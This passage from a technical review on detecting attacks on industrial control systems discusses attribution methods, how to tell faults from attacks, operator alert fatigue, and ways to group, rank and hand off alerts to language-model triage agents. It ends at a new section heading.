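In the example with readings of (1.0, 2.0, 1.0), the score is the sum of the squared residuals, 0.67. In normal periods when the first and third sensors read 1.0, the second also reads 1.0, and replacing the falsified 2.0 with 1.0 lowers the score to zero. A method that draws replacements from any normal period might pick 3.0, from a time when all three sensors read 3.0. The score would then rise to 2.67, as if the falsified reading had made the window look more normal. Mishra and colleagues criticise methods such as KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, for creating unrealistic combinations like this.

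On SWaT, the first three entries of their list contained an average of 54% of the attacked components. The figure was 39% for ShaTS, a related method for time series, and 6% for KernelSHAP. Their results for individual attacks show how uneven this performance was:

| Entries the operator checks | Attacks with every target found | Some targets found | No target found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 17 | 5 | 14 |
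| First 5 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| First 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

At least one failure was unavoidable, because one of the 36 attacks targeted a valve that is missing from the data. Attacks on several components were a more general weakness. There were at least 12 of these, and the first three entries included every target in only one, attack 38. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a similar weakness on SWaT. Its CAA score, apparently a measure of attribution accuracy, falls from 89% for attacks on one point to 76% for attacks on several and 68% for stealthy attacks.

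Some of the correct answers were also much clearer than others. In attack 41, the falsified level sensor received 95% of the total attribution. In attack 33, where Koistinen and colleagues' first alert had pointed to the wrong stages, the right sensor ranked in the top three but received only 13%. Operators should see these shares as well as the ranking, because they need to search more widely when no entry dominates.

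The method could perform worse in service. Mishra and colleagues give results for all 36 attacks, including some that detectors usually miss, so they probably chose the windows from the attack labels rather than from alerts. That would avoid much of the timing problem that Fung and colleagues found. Each explanation took about 22 seconds, which is acceptable for a few alerts a day but too slow to run on every reading.

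Mishra and colleagues also tested the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that it identified the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. This is encouraging evidence from real production, but it is hard to compare with the SWaT results because the study gives neither the number of cases nor results for a competing method.

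### Fault, planned change or attack

An operator who has found the right instrument still has to work out why it is behaving unusually. Process data can narrow the possibilities:

| What the readings show | What this suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor disagrees with several related ones | The reading is wrong | Whether the sensor failed or someone falsified it |
| A valve reports "open" but no water flows | The valve or its signal is wrong | Whether it is stuck or someone is interfering with it |
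| All readings agree but are outside their usual range | The process has really changed | Whether staff, a worn machine or an intruder changed it |

The intrusion at Muleshoe belongs in the last row. The readings were accurate, and an employee could have entered the same set-point as the intruders. In such a case, checking a maintenance log or calling the previous shift might reveal the cause faster than any analysis of the readings.

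Ahmed and colleagues found in 2020 that most of their interviewees had no method for telling attacks from faults. They illustrate the difficulty with pressure readings from two events on a water-distribution testbed, a staged leak attack and a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector would treat the two events alike.

Ahmed and colleagues expect faults to be random and abrupt, and attacks to last longer and change several devices at once. They also note that a failed inlet valve changes the flow reading, whereas a failed flow meter does not move the valve. This difference can help distinguish a broken meter from a broken valve, but an attacker who falsifies only the meter reading produces the same pattern as a broken meter.

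The other clues are also unreliable. Faults on Hartung and colleagues' distillation plant developed gradually, and a single power failure can affect many devices. An attacker can also imitate a fault. Redundant sensors help to identify a wrong reading, unless an attacker has changed them all, but they do not show what caused the error.

Such clues still change the odds. Suppose a plant has 50 sensor faults and one attack a year, each causing one alert. If simultaneous changes in several devices are ten times as common in attacks as in faults, an alert with this pattern has about a 17% chance (10 in 60) of being an attack. If the controller's log also contains an unexplained command, and such commands are 100 times as common in attacks, the chance rises to about 95%. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but the example shows how much a second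 source of evidence can add.

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that analysts of distributed energy systems, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, already combine physical measurements with software evidence by hand. Because this is slow, the researchers propose automating part of it. Their method starts from the measurement named in an incident report and traces it back through the control software to where it entered, and forward to the commands it influenced. It then compares these paths with logged events and with patterns typical of known causes.

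They tested the method on five cases involving faults, false data and corrupted memory, including one that explores how it could reach the wrong conclusion. Five cases are enough to show that the method can work, but not to estimate how often it fails. The method also needs the control software's code, which many plants may be unable to get from their vendors.

### Readable models and added explanations

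A model that an engineer can read makes diagnosis easier. GeCo has one equation for each channel, so an alert identifies the channel whose equation failed and the few inputs that could have caused the failure. In the earlier example with the falsified inflow, the residual appears on the wrong sensor, but the equation leaves only three instruments to check: the level sensor and the two flow meters.

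Wolsing and colleagues connected channels that appear in each other's equations and counted the steps from each alert to the attacked component. The average was 0.5 steps, so many alerts were on the attacked component itself. This average excludes channels with no connection to the rest. In SWaT's attack 8, which set a pressure reading above 40, GeCo flagged that sensor and the level sensor of a tank further along. A plot then showed the pressure well above its predicted value during the attack.

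Wolsing and colleagues also interviewed six engineers and security specialists, showing each three attacks and one false alert from SWaT's first tank. The participants misread only one of the 18 attack cases. Three recognised the false alert and two others could find no attack in it. One participant said that the selection of data would "increase the reaction speed", but the researchers did not time the diagnoses or give anyone the same cases without GeCo's help. They chose a simple part of the plant that participants could understand quickly, so the results may not apply to a process with hundreds of channels.

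Adding explanations afterwards lets a plant keep its existing detector. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes 2024 work at the University of Bristol that added SHAP and three other explanation methods to two detectors on SWaT. Outside experts quoted in the article argue that operators need to know the cause of an alert, but the article gives no figures on how quickly operators found it.

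*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its detector learns the normal range of each sensor's level, trend and variability for every combination of valve and pump states. When a reading leaves its range, a language model receives the violated limits and the state of the equipment, then suggests possible causes and checks. The language model also judges cases where the detector finds no matching operating state. The evidence for these explanations is qualitative. A clearly written suggestion can still be wrong, especially if the detector has flagged a sensor that is only reacting to the real problem.

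None of these studies shows that either approach shortens diagnosis. GeCo's interviews are the most direct evidence that people can use a detector's output to find an attack. A readable model is therefore the better starting point if it detects attacks about as well as the alternatives on the plant's own data. If it does not, the combined ranking from Fung and colleagues or the method from Mishra and colleagues could provide a list of places to look.

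A plant could test whether explanations help by giving two groups of operators the same recorded alerts, one with explanations and one without, and timing how long each group takes to find the right component and choose a response. The test should include some wrong explanations, because sending a technician to a healthy pump could take more time than the explanations save.

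## How false alerts affect operators' trust and response

An alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and people act less often on alerts that usually turn out to be false. Researchers call this decline in attention and response alert fatigue. The earlier cost model therefore overstates the detector's benefit by counting every flagged attack as caught.

### Response rates follow apparent reliability

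In experiments, people tend to respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, a pattern called probability matching that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described for alarms in 1995. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise later experiments in which people learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and complied with its alarms at about those rates, whether or not the task was safety-critical. In two experiments from 1995, people also responded more slowly to an unreliable system because they spent time checking whether each alarm was real.

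Matching is a poor strategy. If half of all alerts are real and an investigation is cheap, the operator should investigate every alert, but an operator who matches ignores half of the real ones. The table applies matching to the illustrative plant from the cost model, which is attacked once a year.

| False-positive rate | Alerts that are real | Attacks the detector flags | Attacks flagged and acted on, with matching |
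|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 95% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 70% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 32% | 50% | 16% |

The 0.1% setting was the cheapest when operators investigated every alert and never stopped the plant. With matching, the strictest setting protects the plant best, even though it makes the detector miss half the attacks.

The first three rows lie far below the 25% to 75% range in those experiments, so the exact figures mean little. People may also stop matching. Layman and Roden note that when an alarm comes with too little information to check it, people tend to respond to all alarms or to none. This is a concern for process-data detectors, whose alerts often show only that some readings are unusual.

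### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which is carrying on as usual when none does. Operators comply too little if they ignore alerts, and rely too much on the detector if they stop checking the equipment because it is quiet. Wiczorek and Meyer reported in 2016 that false alarms affected both, while misses affected only reliance.

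Plant operators find out about a false alert within hours, when the investigation turns up nothing, but they may never learn of a missed attack, especially if it did no visible damage. Their opinion of a detector therefore probably depends mostly on its false alerts.

Some experiments have found that false alarms harm trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of these experiments used difficult detection tasks, and that a study of easy, obvious errors found similar effects for both. People might also judge a missed person more harshly than a false alarm, because a train that brakes for an object mistaken for a person may only arrive late.

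The same study cites a 2025 experiment in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in the detector. Asking operators about their trust therefore can't replace measuring what they do.

### Half false against 86% false

Layman and Roden measured how false alerts affect decisions about computer intrusions. They recruited 52 volunteers at a North Carolina university through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and decided which alerts to pass to a senior colleague. The alerts concerned "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The volunteers did not learn how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

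| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% can be explained by the smaller share of real alerts in the second group, though Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real alerts became better at recognising false ones. In the first group, which saw equal numbers of real and false alerts, an escalated alert had 4 to 1 odds of being real. If the same people had judged 7 real and 43 false alerts equally well, the odds would have been 4 × 7/43, or 0.65, which is a precision of 39%. The second group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%. The extra false alerts made people about 40% slower, but there is little sign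 that people became worse at judging each alert.

The experiment does not show whether people miss more real attacks. The average share of real alerts that participants escalated fell from 78% to 69%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the second group had only seven real alerts to find. Layman and Roden also mention an experiment on phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock, in which detection suffered only when 99% of the signals were false. At a plant where one alert in 118 is real, the false share is slightly higher, about 99.2%.

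A session of under an hour also cannot show fatigue that builds up over months. There is some evidence from professionals working in hospitals. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff responded more slowly to real events. However, nurses can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient, while a plant operator may have to send someone to a pumping station.

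### What "99% false positives" measures

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four did not.

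The 99% in the title is the share of alerts that are false, so precision is 1%. This differs from the false-positive rate, the share of normal events that trigger an alert. The illustrative plant detector has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, but about 99% of its alerts are also false. Alahmadi and colleagues based the title's figure on analysts' descriptions of their work and did not count alerts in the centres' records.

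The term "false positive" covers two kinds of alert. The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed used "false alarm" only for an alert with no security event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. They attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, which may help explain why an earlier interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

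Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, worked with a real centre to measure its alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites figures from one measured centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these were real attacks, while 49% were benign triggers, meaning correct detections of activity with a business reason. Almost all of the alerts were therefore false if benign triggers count as false, but only about half were if they don't.

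Harmless events can also trigger alerts in plants, such as a slow inlet valve or a deliberately lowered tank level in the SWaT water-treatment testbed. A better model might still raise these alerts, because the readings are unusual.

### When ignoring a class of alerts is reasonable

Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine's cybersecurity display on which some warnings result from how the system was installed and never clear. The sailor on watch learns which types are almost always harmless and closes them unread. Conklin and colleagues call that inference rational given the history of false alerts, but "catastrophic when the rare true positive arrives". Their position paper reports no experiment, but the same dilemma applies to any plant with a detector that often raises false alerts.

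By the earlier decision rule, operators at the illustrative plant can ignore a class of alerts if each has less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. Operators can hardly establish a chance that low from experience alone. After 1,000 false alerts in a row, the true chance could plausibly be as high as 1 in 330. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 2,000, an operator would need about 6,000 consecutive false alerts, which would take 57 years at two alerts a week.

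Knowing what caused an alert is a much better reason to dismiss it than a record of similar false alerts. If washing a filter always triggers the same alert, and the controller's log confirms that a wash is under way, the operator can dismiss the alert without having seen thousands like it. But an attacker who knows that operators dismiss every alert from a particular level sensor can falsify that sensor's readings, and its past false alerts are then no evidence that a new one is false.

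When a detection rule produces too many false alerts, its maintainers can add an exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured what happens to these decisions afterward, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of detection rules for computer systems. One rule, for example, flagged the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts.

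Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. An old exclusion can still be correct, but exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a technique, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the most important ones first. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% would also cover an attacker with no special privileges who chose the right filename.

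These records of behaviour are stronger evidence than recollections, but they concern people who maintain shared rules for office computers. Plant operators who ignore an alert may leave no record, in which case nobody can review the decision later.

People can also ignore alerts that no rule has filtered out. Before the 2013 data breach at the US retailer Target, a new detection tool flagged the malware as high-risk. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They think scepticism about the tool may have contributed. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. This precaution is common where false alerts have made people wary of automated action.

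### What people who protect plants report

The most direct evidence about plants comes from *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), which is based on interviews with 18 practitioners who protect these systems. They were asked how they handle alarms now and what they think of using AI for this work. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, according to a 2024 poster by the same researchers, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*.

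The practitioners interviewed described a similar workflow. Before an incident, they set up the detection system that raises alarms. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response. Afterwards, they analyse the data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosis. A detector that only adds alerts would therefore give them more of the work they already find difficult. Fung and colleagues propose also building AI tools for diagnosis and for improving alarm rules.

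AI-based detectors are still uncommon in plants. According to the interviews, barriers include limited data collection, low trust in vendors' technology, regulatory requirements and a lack of technical capability. To build trust, Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works. This recommendation fits the alarm experiments, because a pilot would let people judge a detector's reliability from experience before they depend on it.

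The low trust in these interviews may not come from alert fatigue, because people can distrust a vendor's product before it has raised any false alerts. The study therefore helps explain why plants do not buy detectors, but not how trust changes once they run one.

In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) ran two online surveys of ICS security professionals, one with 32 respondents and another with 20. They collected anonymous-style written answers because all ten experts they first approached declined interviews and focus groups, citing company privacy policies and fear of revealing weaknesses. Respondents described alert overload and desensitisation, which could lead them to overlook signs of an attack. They also mentioned poor security logging in control equipment and weak communication between security and manufacturing teams.

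In the second survey, 95% of respondents wanted a person involved in detection, and 60% (only 12 people) considered human analysts more effective than automated systems at detecting anomalies. Those 12 were giving an opinion, since nobody compared the analysts with a detector on the same attacks.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, from front-line analysts to senior managers, about machine learning in general security work. The interviewees valued its ability to pick up subtle patterns but saw false positives as its overwhelming drawback. Most wanted to use it alongside conventional rules, not as a replacement. Most also cared more about whether the tool classified events correctly than about whether they could understand the model, although researchers often assume that opacity is the main obstacle.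 They did not always find rules easier to understand than models, particularly complicated rules written by somebody else.

Factors other than distrust can also keep people from using a detector or acting on its alerts. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed 15 people at a large financial organisation where analysts made little use of AI tools. The reasons included distrust, weak channels for feedback and worries about job security. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* that taking a plant's network offline to stop an attack can affect safety as well as profit. An operator who believes an alert might therefore still keep the plant running.

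All of these studies rely on self-reports. These help explain why an alert is hard to handle, but analysts who feel desensitised cannot know how many real attacks they have overlooked. The samples are also small and not random. Alahmadi and colleagues, for instance, reached their interviewees through senior managers, mostly at security companies.

### Displayed confidence

People might respond more sensibly than they do by matching if they were shown how likely an alert is to be real. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, examined this idea with two classifiers and a public network traffic dataset. They assumed that missing an attack is ten times as harmful as escalating a false alert. Under that assumption, the threshold for escalating is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, so an analyst should escalate an alert with a 30% chance of being real.

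One study compared three rules: escalate at a score of 50%, escalate at 70%, and escalate at 9% after correcting the scores to match observed frequencies. The 70% rule represented analysts who see raw confidence scores and act only on high ones. It missed more attacks, while the 9% rule greatly reduced the total cost.

These results come from a simulation with no human participants, so they provide little evidence about human trust. The simulation assumed that analysts would use a 70% cut-off, which cannot catch more attacks than a 50% cut-off applied to the same scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with human participants but have not run it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a detector's false-alert rate or displayed confidence while plant operators made the decisions.

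### Trusting a detector too much

A detector that rarely raises false alerts can lead operators to trust it too much. Conklin and colleagues summarise research on complacency, in which reliable automation leads people to stop checking for themselves. The effect is stronger when people are busy with several tasks and when the automation's reliability stays constant. A control room whose detector rarely raises alerts meets both conditions for much of the year.

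Suppose operators' routine checks, such as reading a gauge at the tank, would catch 50% of attacks without a detector. Suppose also that after installing one, they act on every alert but feel reassured when there is none, so their checks catch only 10% of the attacks the detector misses.

| Attacks the detector flags | Total caught if checks continue | Total caught if checks decline |
|---|---|---|
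| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 65% | 37% |
| 70% | 85% | 73% |

With these figures, the detector has to flag at least 44% of attacks to make up for the lost checks. An average detection rate can hide the problem, because a detector may flag nearly all attacks of one type and none of another. The detectors Blakely tested flagged almost no replayed readings, which corresponds to the first row. During a replay, the screen looks normal and the detector raises no alert, so the only check left may be the operator walking to the gauge.

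People can also trust an individual alert too readily. Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees feared that explanations would mislead analysts, and a list of suspect sensors presented with confidence could mislead plant operators in the same way.

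## Grouping, delaying and ranking alerts

Operators can receive fewer alerts without a change to the model. Blakely notes that a false-positive budget limits how often a detector flags readings but does not determine how many interruptions those flags cause. Software between the detector and the control room can wait for more flags, combine them, or rank the resulting alerts by urgency.

### Waiting for several flags

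The simplest rule raises an alert after a set number, κ, of consecutive flagged readings. This delays each alert by κ − 1 reading intervals. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) applies the rule to a detector for slugs, which are plugs of liquid that disrupt the flow. For readings taken every five minutes, it suggests starting with a κ of two to four.

Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alert removes more false alerts when false positives are independent than when they come in runs. The earlier detector, which makes a decision every 30 seconds, produces about 29 false positives a day at a 1% false-positive rate. If these are independent, requiring two flags in a row leaves about one false alert every three or four days. But if they come in runs of ten, every run still raises an alert. To prevent that, the plant would have to wait for 11 flags in a row,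 which delays every true alert by five minutes.

*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites intensive-care results in which delaying alarms by 14 seconds cut false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. Those percentages probably don't apply to industrial plants, where a disturbance can last for hours.

A reading that hovers around the threshold can raise the same alert repeatedly. Hysteresis prevents this by clearing an alert only after the reading moves some way back into the normal range. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant, uses hysteresis for its 22 alarms.

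### The bucket algorithm

An attack that produces nine flags, one normal reading and nine more flags never reaches ten in a row. Methods that accumulate evidence, such as GeCo's running total, tolerate such gaps. Gonçalves and colleagues analysed another, the bucket algorithm, which they tested on virtualised servers and not on a plant. It monitors throughput, the number of transactions a server completes per second, and needs its normal mean μ and standard deviation σ. There are B buckets, each with depth D:

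1. The algorithm compares each reading with a reference value, μ − (b − 1)σ, where b is the number of the current bucket.
2. A reading below the reference adds a token to the bucket, and any other reading removes one.
3. When the bucket holds more than D tokens, the algorithm moves to the next bucket, whose reference is one standard deviation lower.
4. When a bucket runs out of tokens, the algorithm returns to the previous one.
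5. When the last bucket overflows, the algorithm raises an alarm.

A brief slowdown adds a few tokens that soon drain away, while a long and severe one fills every bucket. An alarm takes at least about B × D slow readings. Gonçalves and colleagues also derived a formula for the average time to a false alarm. With the probabilities they measured for one type of transaction, it gives:

| Buckets | Depth | Minimum slow readings before an alarm | Average normal readings before a false alarm |
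|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 122 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 304 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 16 million |

Two buckets of depth 15 produce far fewer false alarms than one of depth 30, with the same minimum delay, mostly because of the second bucket. About 54% of normal readings fall below the first reference, so the first bucket fills up even when nothing is wrong. Only 29% fall below the second, so tokens usually drain from the second bucket faster than they arrive. (The paper gives 46% and 71%, but a lower reference cannot have more readings below it, and the paper's false-alarm times follow only from 54% and 29%.) However, a mild slowdown may never fill the second bucket.

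Increasing the depth from 12 to 15 makes false alarms about 15 times rarer and adds at least six slow readings to the delay. These figures assume that successive readings are independent. Slow readings that come in runs would cause false alarms sooner.

To test the algorithm, Gonçalves and colleagues ran a simulated stock-brokerage workload and overloaded the servers in three ways:

| Overload | Detected at depth 12 | Detected at depth 15 |
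|---|---|---|
| Heavy, for 5 minutes | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| Light, ten 15-second bursts | 42 of 42 | 33 of 42 |
| Light, three 15-second bursts | 25 of 42 | 8 of 42 |
| All | 108 of 126 | 82 of 126 |
| False alarms | 12 | 2 |

The deeper buckets removed ten false alarms but missed 26 more overloads, all light. An operator who expects brief attacks would need shallower buckets and have to accept more false alarms.

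The last bucket also overflowed much more often just after an attack than at other quiet times. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to the servers still clearing queues and recovering from errors, much as a plant's tanks take time to settle. At depth 12, they counted 135 of these late alerts, all after heavy overloads.

After an alert, the system uses a timer to discard further alerts for three times the average delay between the start of an attack and its first alarm. That delay was 60 to 69 seconds at depth 12, so the timer runs for three to three and a half minutes. The reported precision of 90% depends on this rule. If all 135 late alerts had counted as false alarms, precision would have been 42%.

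The timer caused no errors in the experiments, but Gonçalves and colleagues chose it after seeing when those late alerts occurred. Silencing alerts for any period can also hide a new event. A plant would have to base the timer's length on its own recovery times, which can last hours.

### Merging related alerts

Merging attaches later alerts to the first one instead of discarding them, so the operator can still see them. Alerts can be merged because they are close in time, like the overlapping false positives that Kim and colleagues merged, or because they concern connected equipment. *OperAItor* points out that one equipment fault can set off several alarms at once, so its agents have to consider the underlying condition instead of treating each alarm as a separate problem.

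The clearest measurement of grouping alerts by connection comes from computer logs. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) groups programs that interact and has the analyst check one program per group. There were about a third as many groups as false positives. A plant could group sensors by pipe connections or by the equations that link them, but this result does not show how much work that would save.

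Merging is also useful when several products watch the same network. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Security Threats Identification for Heterogeneous Events*, sent identical traffic from the HAI control-system testbed to seven security devices. Over 72 hours, the devices raised 6.4 million alerts, about 25 a second. One device raised fewer than 12,000 and another raised 2.5 million. More than 90% of the alerts came before the staged attacks began.

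Jang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on those earlier alerts so that it would learn what the usual false alerts look like. The system shows the administrator the alerts that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly and keeps the others available for a later check. Detectors apply the same method to sensor readings, so this system shares their weakness. An attack that resembles the usual alerts would be left among those the administrator has not read.

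### Requiring agreement between detectors

A system can also wait for evidence from two different sources before raising an alert. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (Ike, Landen and colleagues, 2023) describes BRIDGE, which raises an alert only if unusual activity on a SCADA computer precedes an anomaly in the process data. In the chemical-dosing example, the attacker opens the supply valve too soon after the intake valve. BRIDGE detects the short interval between the commands, then waits 4.7 seconds before checking the process, because the tank takes that long to respond.

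They compared BRIDGE with two earlier methods on data from 11 industrial processes, with 120 attacks and 268 normal cases:

| Method | Attacks detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 118 | 1 |
| SCAPHY (SCADA and process signatures) | 94 | 15 |
| Invariant rules (process data only) | 89 | 17 |

The false-positive figures that Ike and colleagues give, 0.8% for BRIDGE and 13.7% for SCAPHY, are the percentages of alerts that were false. As percentages of normal cases, the false alerts come to 0.4% and 5.6%. The result also depends on the assumption that every attack starts on a SCADA computer. BRIDGE ignores a process anomaly with no earlier SCADA anomaly, so it would miss an attacker who reached the sensors by another route.

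*Sherlock* (2025), a power-grid dataset, includes examples of attacks that only one kind of detector can detect. A compromised field controller may confirm commands without carrying them out, which changes the process but not the network traffic. A new device may appear in the network traffic before it affects the process.

Adding the scores of several detectors avoids some of these losses. *ProvICS* (2026) trained three separate autoencoders on a control-system dataset with 32 attack phases. The autoencoder for computer and controller activity detected 24 phases, the one for Modbus traffic 22, and the one for process data 17. A rule that required all three to agree could have detected at most 17. The sum of their scores detected all 32, with a false-positive rate of 1.40%.

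A stricter setting lowered that rate to 1.31% but missed three phases. At one decision a minute, it would produce about one fewer false positive a day, out of roughly 20. Even the combined system's alerts would therefore need further grouping before a control room could use them.

Timing complicates both approaches. In a simulated factory, *CoFacS* (2025) found that detectors for process data and network traffic flagged the same attack, but one flagged it late. If the system waits too briefly for the second flag, it treats the two as unrelated. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) adds that running several detectors in parallel also burdens operators.

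### Ranking by risk

Operators who cannot check every alert can start with the most suspicious. Risk-based alerting scores each alert using simple facts, such as how many other alerts the same computer has raised. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such facts on eight sets of alerts from a company network and four computer-security testbeds. None of the alerts came from process data.

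The table gives the average AUC, here the probability that a real alert ranks above a false one:

| What raises the score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of alert within an hour | 0.87 |
| Many alerts within a minute | 0.81 |
| High severity level | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing | 0.57 |
| A rare kind of alert | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

The weights of the combination were set for each dataset using only the other datasets. One dataset had 44 real alerts among 9,186. An analyst who checked the top 10% would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity alone. But that top 10% was still about 919 alerts from less than four days, and 95% of them were false.

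The best results also require waiting for alerts that come after the one being ranked, which can delay its score by half an hour or more. With earlier alerts only, the average AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.75, little better than ranking by severity alone. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly filling tank but not for a substation.

A plant with one autoencoder would also gain little from the most useful fact, because all its alerts are of the same kind. It would need several detectors, or a way to classify alerts by the equipment they concern.

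Risk can also build up until it triggers an alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a cloud company in which each suspicious signal of weight w raises the risk r of a user or machine:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. The risk fades over time. When Canale increased the half-life from one hour to 24 hours, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

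### How much of this has been tried in practice

Ndichu and colleagues concluded in their May 2026 survey of alert screening that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". They collected 119 records, including 87 core studies. Only nine of the core studies had evidence from real alert data or working operations, and none of the 30 on linking related alerts did. Only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment.

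Ndichu and colleagues took part in five of the core studies. Without those five, the number of core studies with operational evidence falls from nine to five. The survey covers security operations centres and mentions control systems only briefly, so there is even less evidence for plants.

### Language models in triage

A language model can read an alert, search the logs for related activity and recommend whether a person should investigate. The tests from 2026 used alerts from computer networks or simulated companies. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the models did in these tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97.1% of 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the five attacks, and dismissing every alert would have been correct 86% of the time.

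*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a larger set of 1,247 alerts from a replayed office network. It compared five ways of organising the investigation, and in each the model dismissed at least 40% of the 225 attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. Asking it to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

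They then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third makes the final decision, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This reduced the share of attack alerts that were missed to 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated those two types would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, although nobody could have known in advance which types to choose.

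Canale measured how many attacks disappear completely when a model is allowed to close alerts. In a two-day simulation with 73 attacks, the results were:

| Who screens the alerts | False positives a day | Attacks still visible to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Flash-lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 28 |

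Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also hid 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks.

Canale's final design, a fixed policy, worked better. It sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only if its reported confidence that they are harmless is at least 90%. In three simulations, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 detected attacks. But only 25 of those attacks depended on the model's decision, and in three further simulations it lost four of 23.

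A 90% limit would be too loose for many plants. Even if the stated confidence were accurate, a closed alert could have up to a 10% chance of being real, while the earlier cost example justified investigating any alert with a chance above 1 in 2,000. Stated confidence can also be meaningless, as with Canale's small fine-tuned models, which output 90% for every answer. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) uses a separate component to estimate the probability that the model's verdict is correct, and that estimate would be a better basis for the limit.

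If a plant's detector raises only three alerts a day, a model could collect the maintenance log, the controller's log and the related readings for each alert, and let the operator decide whether to close it. The plant would gain little from having the model close alerts itself.

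## How operators assure a detector before and during use

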